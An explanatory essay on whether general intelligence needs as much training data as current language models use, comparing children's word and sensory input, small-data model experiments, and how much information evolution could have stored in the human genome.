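# How much training data general intelligence needs, and why what evolution learned is hard to replicate

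## What is being asked when we ask how much data general intelligence needs?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text, and from far more of it than any person could read. People also learn a great deal from language, but they become capable of nearly any kind of intellectual work after a tiny fraction of that amount. The question is whether an artificial system as generally capable as a person must always learn from as much text as current models do, or whether a few hundred million words could be enough for a machine too. This matters in practice because the supply of human writing is finite.

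The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million words by adulthood. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, reports training its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, which are units slightly smaller than words. That is over a hundred thousand times as much. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, offers three possible explanations, more than one of which could be true: evolution shaped human brains before they received any data, children see and touch the things that words refer to, and much of what children hear comes in conversations they take part in.

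The blogger Dynomight builds on the evolutionary explanation in "The real data wall is billions of years of evolution", arguing that humans are not proof that little data suffices, because evolution's data came first. A newborn brain arrives with an inheritance, meaning everything that selection supplies to it: wiring, learning rules, drives and a timetable of development. On this view, the few hundred million words a person learns from are only the last part of the data behind human reasoning, and the earlier parts may be hard to reproduce. Dynomight is responding to the many people who infer that, because humans reason well after so few words, a way of learning from that little must exist, and engineers can find it and copy it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* attributes much the same optimism to Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Patel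 raises the same objection as Dynomight but rejects it, arguing that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network.

### Terms

Tokens, as Frank notes, include words, punctuation marks and parts of words. A model might split "The cats slept." into five tokens: "The", "cat", "s", "slept" and the full stop. In ordinary English the average token is a little shorter than a word, so counting tokens instead of words makes little difference when the gap is this large.

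Training changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A straight line on a graph has two parameters, its slope and its height, which together determine the line. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Most parameters in such a network are weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a weight controls how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. The weights start out random. People often compare parameters to brain synapses, though the comparison is loose.

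Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model receives text such as "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make "Paris" more probable. By repeating this over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, geography and a good deal of reasoning. In shorter stages afterwards, developers train the model to follow instructions or to work on particular kinds of problem.

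The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the model's parameters, and it is distinct from what the model learns. If engineers use the same algorithm to train one model on Chinese novels and another on computer code, the two models will have very different knowledge but will have acquired it in the same way. In a brain, the learning algorithm is whatever process changes the connections between neurons in response to experience. A child's advantage over a language model could come from knowledge present at birth, a better learning algorithm, or both.

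Something has to choose the learning algorithm, and that choice can itself be a search. An engineer who is unsure how much to change the parameters at each step may train ten small models with different step sizes and keep the best. Each training run is an inner loop, and the search across runs is the outer loop. For animals, the inner loop is learning within one lifetime and the outer loop is natural selection, which keeps some ways of building a brain and discards others. But nobody designed the algorithm that evolution adjusted. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* points out that an outer-loop search like the engineer's adjusts settings within an algorithm that a person designed and can read.

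Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can recognise zebras after three photographs is more sample-efficient at this task than a network that needs three thousand. Comparing learners this way requires measuring their skill on comparable tests. Frank warns that researchers usually test language models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, so part of the apparent difference in efficiency may come from the tests. He expects a gap to remain even after fairer comparisons, because adults pass most of the tests given to language models despite having encountered far less language than the models have.

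Finally, a prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing its data, and it makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. Someone who finds the street wet concludes that it has rained, and considers a burst water main only if the sky has been clear all day. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that today's AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", whereas humans are intelligent about simple things from the start.

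### Three examples, with and without a hint

A guessing game shows how much depends on the prior. One player secretly picks a rule that some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 fit. The other player learns that 20 and 35 fit and 8 does not, and must guess whether 50 fits.

Without a hint, the player learns nothing from the three facts about the other 97 numbers. Each of the hundred numbers may fit the rule or not, independently of the rest, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible rules. The three facts reduce these to 2<sup>97</sup>, and exactly half of those include 50. To be sure of the rule, the player has to ask about all hundred numbers.

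Now suppose the player also has a hint that the rule is always "multiples of some whole number". Only 100 rules are left, one for each number from 1 to 100. If 20 fits, the rule's number must divide 20, so it is 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20. If 35 fits as well, it can only be 1 or 5. Since 8 does not fit, it cannot be 1, so the rule is "multiples of 5" and 50 fits.

So the same game takes a hundred examples or three, depending on what the player starts with, and we can't say how many it requires until we specify that. We can also measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Singling out one rule among 2<sup>100</sup> takes 100 bits, while singling out one among 100 takes fewer than seven. The hint, which is one short sentence, supplies the other 93 or so.

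A hint can also mislead. If the secret rule had been "greater than 10", the three facts would have been the same. The player with the hint would have been certain the answer was "multiples of 5" and been wrong about 74 of the hundred numbers. Most priors in real learners are softer. They make some conclusions more likely without ruling out the rest, and enough contrary evidence can override the prior.

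The count also depends on where the hint came from. If the player worked it out over a thousand earlier rounds, the last round took three examples if we count only that round, and several thousand if we include the earlier ones. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition in training language models on "human-sized" amounts of text, had to settle this question in their rules. The rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) let entrants use a second model trained on any amount of text. If this helper only writes practice text, that text counts towards the entrant's limit of 100 million words, but the helper's own training text does not. If the entrant's model instead learns from the full set of probabilities the helper assigns to each next token, a technique called distillation, every word the helper trained on counts as well. There is no agreed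 equivalent rule for evolution, and some of the dispute over how little data people need is about which way to count.

The same difficulty comes up without evolution. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which Patel contrasts with the enormous data sets behind self-driving cars. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that those hours are fine-tuning, a brief period of extra training for a learner that already knows a lot. Counting all the teenager's waking hours, at sixteen a day for sixteen years, gives about 93,000 hours, more than 4,000 times the driving practice. Patel accepts the correction but still estimates that the car makers use at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager. That comparison starts the count at birth, which is itself a choice of starting point.

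### Two things that "general intelligence" can name

General intelligence can mean the ability to do most of the intellectual tasks that people do. It can also mean the ability to learn any new task about as easily as a person does, which requires different data.

Broad performance can in principle come from training on each task in advance. Patel describes the industry as taking this approach, with hundreds of experts writing worked examples and grading criteria for each skill, down to specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. He adds that the inefficiency may matter little commercially, because a company pays for the training once and uses it in billions of sessions. In this sense, the data requirement is a total over all the tasks, and it depends on how many there are and how much they have in common.

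General learning ability can be tested only on tasks that nobody prepared the learner for. Frank's example is learning the rules of a new board game at school, which even children who have heard comparatively little language can do. The data requirement therefore has two parts: the data needed to become such a learner, and the data needed for each new task afterwards. Patel thinks machines do worse than people on the second part as well as the first, since an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

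Language models have some of this ability, since they can do tasks that are new to them when the prompt includes instructions and a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. It seems to depend on scale, since Choshen and colleagues still list it as an open problem for models trained on BabyLM's small data sets. What a model learns this way is also temporary, whereas people keep adding to what they know for decades. As Transformer explains, a conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and further training on something new can overwrite what the model already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

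A bright ten-year-old has plenty of general learning ability but could not do most professional jobs. A language model can draft contracts, write software and explain organic chemistry, a range that no single person has. So the two figures in the puzzle measure the data used to produce different abilities. A few hundred million words, together with whatever else people have, produce someone who can learn almost any trade and has learned one or two, while tens of trillions of tokens produce a system with usable skill in hundreds of fields. Some of that text may have gone toward breadth that no human learner needs.

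### Amount, fidelity and coverage

"Data" also refers to several different things. The World Bank names quantity, quality and diversity as the aspects that matter for AI models. A similar division into amount, fidelity and coverage is the most useful for comparing people, machines and evolution.

Our World in Data (2025) explains the amount of training data with the example of a friend using photographs to learn to tell birds apart. If there are 100 different photographs, the size of the training data is 100. Going through them again adds exposure but no new data. Similarly, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) notes that reading a thousand-word article ten times uses only one article but gives ten thousand words of exposure. BabyLM limits both. A model in its main English track may train on up to 100 million words of text and process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

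Fidelity is how closely the data reproduce the features of the world that matter for what is to be learned. Blurred black-and-white photographs are good enough for telling a heron from a sparrow, but useless for telling a willow warbler from a chiffchaff, which birdwatchers often separate by leg colour. A simulated chessboard leaves out nothing that matters to the game, and AlphaZero, a program that learned from simulated games, mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer. A simulated street always leaves something out, and it can be hard to know beforehand whether the omission matters.

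Coverage is the range of situations that the data include. A model trained on a hundred sharp photographs of robins would not learn what owls look like, and a million more photographs of robins would not help. Adding examples makes up for poor coverage only when they show situations that the data didn't already include.

The three properties can vary independently. A child sees and hears the world directly, at full fidelity, but this experience comes from a few households and usually one or two languages. Text from the internet covers almost every subject that people write about, but it conveys poorly what they seldom put into words, such as how a full kettle feels to lift. Evolution worked on real animals in real surroundings, with far more experience than any single life contains, but it covered only what those animals encountered. For nearly all of that time, this included no writing or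 arithmetic.

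## How much data does a person learn from, and how much does a language model?

### Counting words

Patel's estimate of 200 million words assumes 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day. That makes 32,000 words a day, 11.7 million a year and 210 million in 18 years. The hourly rate is questionable because it requires an average of one word every 1.8 seconds from waking to bedtime.

Researchers can use a wearable recorder to check how many words young children hear. Around Denver, children in 329 families carried one in a pocket for a day at a time, and software counted the adult speech within range. Those older than four months heard an average of about 12,600 words in a 12-hour day. *Growing Up in a Digital World*, a study of language development at age two, gives a higher average, 17,267 words a day for 84 children, with large differences between homes.

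| Speech around the child | Words a day | Words a year | By age 18, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietest of the 84 homes | 4,228 | 1.5 million | 28 million |
| Denver average | 12,600 | 4.6 million | 83 million |
| Average of the 84 homes | 17,267 | 6.3 million | 113 million |
| Patel's assumption | 32,000 | 11.7 million | 210 million |
| Most talkative of the 84 homes | 34,418 | 12.6 million | 226 million |

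So 2,000 words an hour fits only the most talkative homes. But the recordings cover early childhood and count only adults speaking nearby, and older children also read. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month for the first years of life. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers started from 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounded up to set their limit of 100 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of 350 million words for someone of college age. For an adult, 200 million is a reasonable working figure, though the true number could easily be half or twice that.

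Some children learn language with very little speech directed at them. Among the Tsimane', a people of Bolivia, adults may speak directly to young children for only about half a minute an hour, according to *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences*. At 150 words a minute, that is 1,200 words in a waking day, or about 2 million by age five. Tsimane' children may overhear much more, but it is unclear how much they learn from it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies of children learning English in which overheard speech had only a limited effect.

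The counts are easier to find for language models, at least when companies release the model itself. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In 2025, Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3, and Meta used 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their totals, but Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

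Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million words, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. At this scale, the uncertainty about how many words a person learns from hardly matters. V4-Pro's training text is 94,000 times the college-age estimate of 350 million words, and 660,000 times a low estimate of 50 million. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training text into years of listening, at 30,000 words a day. At that rate, the training text for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would take 730 years to hear, and V4-Pro's would take about three million.

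### Counting what the senses take in

A common reply to these ratios is that people also see, hear and touch things, and that this experience makes up the difference. Eighteen years of 16-hour days contain about 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> waking seconds. If the senses take in roughly 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second, the total is 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 50 petabytes. A token is about four characters long, and each character of English adds roughly one bit of information beyond what the preceding text predicts. V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens therefore hold about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, so on this count the person has had 3,000 times as much data as the model.

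Measuring a person's output instead of their sensory input reverses the result. Human behaviour amounts to only about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, at about one bit per character. Over 18 years that gives 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which is 30,000 times less than the model's text. Output doesn't measure how much data a person has learned from. But the input and output figures differ by a factor of a hundred million, and a comparison between people and models can give almost any result in between.

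The raw figure is a poor guide because most of the input is redundant, meaning the rest already predicts it. When someone reads at a desk for an hour, the wall behind the screen sends nearly the same light into their eyes for 3,600 seconds, and there is almost nothing more to learn from it after the first second. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dismisses the raw bit rate as meaningless for this reason.

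The eye removes much of the repetition. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has seen over fifty times as much data as the largest language models of the time were trained on. He assumed each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries ten bytes per second. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest about ten bits, an eighth as much, and the two eyes see largely the same scene. With both corrections, vision delivers around 12 million bits per second to the brain, and 18 years of it amounts to about 36 times as much data as V4-Pro's training text.

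Even that signal is repetitive, since a child sees the same kitchen every morning. Tokens may be a more useful unit, because engineers already convert pictures into tokens for models, typically a few hundred or a thousand per picture. Suppose a person takes in one new picture a second, worth 250 tokens. Over 18 years this makes 100 billion tokens, which falls within Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions for all the senses together. One picture a second is a guess, since nobody knows the right rate. If the total is 100 billion tokens, V4-Pro's text is 330 times as large as everything the person has taken in, compared with a ratio of over 100,000 for words alone. A full comparison would also include the images, sound and video that many current models train on.

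### People who grow up without sight, hearing or touch

By some estimates, vision supplies over 99 per cent of the bits that reach the brain, so a person blind from birth receives about a hundredth of the usual sensory data. If people could learn from few words because they take in so much sensory data, blind people should need far more words than others or end up much less capable. Patel points out that blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as anyone else, except on tasks that need the missing sense. Gwern draws the same conclusion from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is often normal in deaf and blind people even when they do worse on language tasks.

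Losing two senses need not prevent general intelligence. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned mostly through touch, yet she earned a university degree and wrote books. Touch does not seem to be essential either. A patient known in the medical literature as KS has apparently had no sense of touch since birth, and no proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. KS is still reasonably intelligent, and seems to have learned to control movement partly by watching it.

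These cases are strong evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently because they receive petabytes of data, but weaker evidence against the idea that people need some sensory experience. Each of these people lacked some senses but had others, and the senses overlap. A child can learn that a cup is hollow by looking into it or by putting a hand inside. Nobody has learned from words alone, as a model trained only on text does. All of these people could also act on the world and observe the result, so the evidence can't separate the value of sensation from the value of experiment. Keller also had a year and a half of sight and hearing before her illness, and KS is a single patient.

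Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent, but he gives no count to support this. A deaf child whose family signs may get language all day that a recorder in the child's pocket would not pick up.

Measuring a person's lifetime input also leaves out what evolution contributed. A person born blind inherits a brain that evolved in sighted ancestors to use vision. That brain might be good at forming ideas about objects and space from whatever evidence it gets. If so, the blind person's success shows how little sensory data a human brain needs, and a network starting from random weights may need much more.

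### What models learn from a child's share of words

The best-known test in the BabyLM competition, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues report best scores of 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, both from a design called GPT-BERT. Individual adults score about 90 per cent. Children have nearly adult syntax by age five, after hearing some 50 million words. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a model trained only on French reaches 86 per cent on a similar test of Quebec French, so the result is not limited to English.

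Conventional training can do worse with far more text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports BLiMP scores of 74 and 80 per cent for two small models that had each processed about 300 billion tokens, over two thousand times the BabyLM limit. GPT-BERT has some advantages on this test, because it goes through its text several times and learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. Even so, for everyday grammar, much of the apparent need for data seems to come from how engineers usually train models.

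Models trained on little text do worse on rarer grammar. English speakers know to ask "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" rather than "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", although young children seldom hear such questions. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on under 100 million words hardly beat guessing at forming these questions, whatever text they had learned from.

The models do even worse on tests of world knowledge. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* compares ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of September 2026. They scored between 36 and 41 per cent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would score 37.5, and between 17 and 29 per cent on tracking objects that someone moves from place to place. A five-year-old knows a good deal about where things end up when people move them, and learned much of it by watching and handling things.

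Child-sized training also fails to produce dependable in-context learning, which is probably the most important of the failures for the question of general intelligence. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tried to test their entrants' models with prompts instead of extra training, but gave up. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as much language as 12 to 25 people encounter while growing up.

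The training text only loosely resembles what a child hears. A model may go through it ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Only about a tenth of the words in the best GPT-BERT's training corpus came from conversations with children. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) raised their multilingual model's score by 11 points with three changes, one of which was to train on text that a large language model had summarised and translated.

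However, more realistic text does not reliably help. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. Either children generalise differently from what they hear, or they respond to something a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking to them.

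Frank measured one such difference using parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at ages from 8 to 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the child's age raised to some power. If the power were 1, each hour of language would count the same, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. The fitted powers were between 10.6 and 13.3, so the odds rise at least 1,500-fold between the first and second birthdays. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

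Small GPT-2 models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had powers of about 1, meaning that evidence about each word accumulated at a steady rate. The analysis can't show why children's learning speeds up, because it only fits a curve to parents' reports. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, and the words they already know help them work out new ones, so both may contribute.

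Pictures could supply some of what transcripts lack. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024). They trained a network to match frames from 61 hours of video with transcripts of what people were saying at that moment. The video came from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and it covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The network then had to pick which of four pictures went with a word, such as "ball". It was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67 per cent on the same test. The new network scored only 35 per cent with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which were unlike anything in the child's home.

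Gwern counts this study and BabyLM as evidence that networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. The scores support that for common grammar and a few dozen familiar objects, but they provide little evidence about anything harder. The network also had an advantage over the child because its transcripts already divided the speech into words.

So far, adding pictures has not made models better at language. In the third BabyLM contest, the best model with pictures averaged 56 on the language tests, against 63 for the best text-only model. Charpentier and colleagues received only one entry in the picture category, and suspect that the ready-made image features they supplied held the models back. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new competition on learning from images and language together, emphasizing long recordings from a child's point of view.

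### Driving and StarCraft

The most dramatic comparisons between people and machines concern a single skill, such as playing StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army while fighting an opponent. A person can become competitive in well under a year. AlphaStar, a program from DeepMind, reached the game's highest rank, Grandmaster, in 2019. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 human games, which at about ten minutes each come to 18 years of play. Several versions of the program then played against one another for 44 days, many games at a time, for a total of roughly 13,300 years of play.

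As with the teenage driver, the count changes if it includes earlier life, because a 20-year-old who takes up StarCraft has already been awake for about 13 years. In that time the player learned to read a screen, use a mouse and expect soldiers to shoot and walls to block the way. AlphaStar's practice is about 1,000 times as long as those 13 years, compared with 13,000 times as long as a single year. In experiments with simpler games, disguising such familiar cues slows people down drastically, so the earlier years clearly matter. It is less clear how many of them to count, since most of what a person does in 20 years has no bearing on StarCraft.

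Waymo's self-driving cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. A person learning to drive who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 300,000 times as far. At that speed, Waymo's miles take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has spent awake. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times the 16-year-old's waking hours. These figures are not true counts of training data, because the companies do not learn equally from every mile, and they add billions of simulated miles.

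Including the teenager's earlier years makes the ratios much smaller, but machines still can't do what the teenager does. Engineers have no general-purpose learning algorithm that could train for the equivalent of 16 years on videos, text and virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 20 hours. Such an algorithm would probably have given the companies an easier way to build a self-driving car.

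## How much information could evolution have stored in the genome?

All the counts so far begin at birth or later. If evolution also supplied data, nearly all of the results reach each newborn through the genome, the DNA that parents pass to their children. DNA is a long chain of base pairs. Each base pair is one of four kinds, which takes two yes-or-no answers to specify, so it stores at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most about 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. People carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

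DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at one byte for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, would fill 1.6 terabytes, which is 2,000 times as much.

### From 800 megabytes to 7.5

Much of the genome seems to do little. When a position matters, most changes to it leave their carriers with fewer offspring, so selection keeps removing those changes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) says that selection protects at least 7 per cent of the human genome in this way. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the share under detectable selection at less than 15 per cent. These bounds put the part of the genome under selection at between 56 and 120 megabytes.

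According to Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, the genome has roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and their coding sequences take up about 1.5 per cent of it, or 12 megabytes. An estimate of the genome's information should also include the DNA that controls which genes a cell uses. Neurons and liver cells, for example, contain the same genes but use different ones. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, consider these controls at least as important as the proteins for the form an organism takes.

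Nobody has measured how much of the genome concerns the brain, partly because many genes that are active there also work in other organs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, suggested 7.5 megabytes in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation with Scott Alexander. He started from 750 megabytes for the whole genome and guessed, in round numbers, that 90 per cent of it is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain.

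The AI researcher Steven Byrnes disputes what the 7.5 megabytes contain, but not the size. He thinks they hold learning algorithms, plans for connecting brain regions, and rules for scoring outcomes as good or bad, all of which programmers already write into their code. Yudkowsky doubts that anything like current training methods could produce the same result as this wiring code and a childhood.

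Estimates based on counting protected positions can also be badly wrong. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with a version of a standard model of evolution in which the effect of each base pair depends on all the others. In this model, a genome of 5 million base pairs gets stuck after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would make it worse. Selection then protects all 5 million positions, so counting them at two bits each gives 10 million bits. Yet nearly all of the sequence is unchanged from the random one the model started with. Interactions between positions are also common in real genomes, though less extreme.

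Counting can also miss information that is spread over many positions. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 positions, each with a better and a worse variant. Selection on each position was so weak that the better variant turned up only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. That is 0.088 bits per position, or 88 bits in total. Stretches of DNA where biologists detect no selection could hold a lot of information this way. The ceiling of 0.8 gigabytes is the only figure here that doesn't depend on judging which DNA carries information.

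### The genomic bottleneck

Even the whole genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. In *Critique of Pure Learning*, he contrasts humans with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying one of 302 neurons takes nine bits, so listing where every synapse leads would take about 63,000 bits. The worm's genome holds about 100 million bits, enough for more than a thousand such lists.

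A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Identifying one neuron takes 37 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes at least 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, even without recording how strong each connection is. That is 580,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador, using rounder numbers, says the genome is too small by a factor of a million.

| Part of the human genome | Size | How many times larger the list of synapses is |
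|---|---|---|
| All of it | 800 MB | 580,000 |
| Under detectable selection, high estimate (15%) | 120 MB | 3.9 million |
| Under detectable selection, low estimate (7%) | 56 MB | 8.3 million |
| Coding for proteins (1.5%) | 12 MB | 39 million |
| Wiring the brain, Yudkowsky's guess (1%) | 7.5 MB | 62 million |

The genome therefore can't specify every connection in the brain, and Zador concludes that it contains rules for wiring instead. A rule such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type" takes few bits to store and can determine millions of synapses. A newborn's wiring must then be much simpler than the number of synapses suggests, and the remaining detail in an adult brain must come from chance and experience.

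### What a small genome rules out

Patel's objection that the genome is too small to hold a trained network rests on this mismatch. He is right that the genome can't specify arbitrary parameters. There are 2<sup>6.4 billion</sup> possible genomes of human length, so there are at most that many inherited starting points. A network the size of V4-Pro, at one byte per parameter, has 2<sup>12.8 trillion</sup> possible settings, so almost all of them are out of reach, however the embryo reads its DNA. Similarly, a program a few lines long can print a trillion digits of pi, but not a particular sequence of a trillion random digits.

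In a LessWrong discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one commenter suggests treating DNA as a seed, a short input from which a fixed procedure generates a whole organism. The reply is that such a procedure doesn't provide useful design on its own. For example, the video game Minecraft generates landscapes from seeds, but someone who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe would have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> seeds to find it. Development can turn a small genome into an enormous brain, but selection can choose only among the brains that some genome produces.

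However, a trained network's parameters reflect regularities in its data, so a much shorter description might capture some of its skill. Zador's group has compressed small trained networks a hundredfold or more while keeping much of their skill. Unrelated facts are harder to compress because no rule generates, for example, the names of capital cities or the boiling points of solvents, so each must be stored separately. The genome is too small to hold anything like V4-Pro's store of facts, but it has room for a strong prior.

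A small amount of inherited information could also replace a large amount of data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand. It takes about a million tosses to be reasonably sure which it is, yet the answer is a single bit. An animal born with that bit wouldn't need the tosses. Evolution can acquire such bits because a slight advantage, repeated over many lives, affects which animals leave descendants. Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes contain 60 million bits. If some of them answer questions on which one lifetime provides little evidence, they could replace far more data than they contain.

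### How fast selection can add information

Evolution also needed time to fill this space. Selection works only through who leaves offspring, which reveals little about any particular gene, since a child with an unusually good brain may still die of an infection. If a couple has 16 children and two survive to reproduce, selection has kept one-eighth of the possibilities, or three bits of information. Those three bits are spread across all of the children's traits, including their teeth, immune systems and brains.

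Motoo Kimura was among the first to express such a limit mathematically. His 1961 paper, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. In both his analysis and a later one by R. P. Worden (1995), the information gained in a generation cannot exceed the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that Worden's limit of roughly one bit per generation applies to the whole species, however many couples it contains.

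In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky used a limit of this kind to estimate the size of the useful genome. Mammals miscopy about one base pair in 100 million each generation. If removing each harmful mutation requires one death, he argued, mammals can maintain only about 100 million meaningful base pairs, or 25 megabytes. But the results of his own computer simulation did not match this estimate. A second version, by the programmer Wei Dai, suggested that selection might be able to maintain the entire genome, and Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure.

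The simulated animals reproduced sexually, which can let selection add information to the genome much faster. The physicist David MacKay calculated that a population gains at most about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation. With recombination, the shuffling of both parents' DNA, the gain can be of the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits, which for the human genome is about 80,000 bits per generation.

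The square root comes from how much siblings differ. Suppose two parents differ at 10,000 positions, and at each one a child randomly gets the better or the worse variant. Most children get about 5,000 of the better variants, give or take 50. If only the half with more of the better variants reproduce, the average number of better variants rises by about 40 in one generation, because each death removes many bad variants together.

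This assumes that every position adds its own fixed amount to fitness. Worden objects that no real organism works like that, and concludes that his own limit stands.

Hledík and colleagues derive a more general limit, which covers populations with and without recombination:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which both parents are subject to selection. *C* is the cost of selection, in bits. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average number, *C* is 1. If half leaves 20 per cent more offspring than average and the other half leaves 20 per cent fewer, *C* is about 0.03.

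For humans, Hledík and colleagues take *k* = 2, *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03. *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have as much influence as in the real one. These values give a limit of 600 bits per generation, which over a million generations would be enough to fill a tenth of the genome.

They think it unlikely that evolution went that fast, because a population approaches the limit only when selection on each position is weak. A new variant that makes no difference to fitness has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eventually spreading through a population of 10,000. Weak selection can slightly improve those odds at thousands of positions at once, though chance still largely determines which variants spread. Strong selection could spread one variant in a single generation by stopping everyone without it from reproducing, but this gains very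 little information for the number of individuals prevented from reproducing. Kimura's and Worden's limits were stricter because they left out chance. Real selection is sometimes strong, and it can reverse direction when conditions change, undoing earlier gains.

Even the slow limit allows a lot of information over the whole history of animals. If the ancestors of humans averaged one generation a year for 600 million years, one bit per generation would add up to 75 megabytes. The choice of limit matters more for recent changes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, or about 260,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 32 kilobytes in that time, about the size of 5,000 words of plain text. At 600 bits, it could have added 20 megabytes. Either amount has to cover changes to the whole body. If the low figure is closer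 to the truth, most of what helps people learn is older than our species, or the human addition is very compact.

### Evolution, lifetimes and culture

Learning within a lifetime has many more chances to store information than evolution does. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second. That makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, in which evolution takes one step. In most animals, everything an individual learned is lost when it dies, but people pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that if only one ten-thousandth survives this way, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

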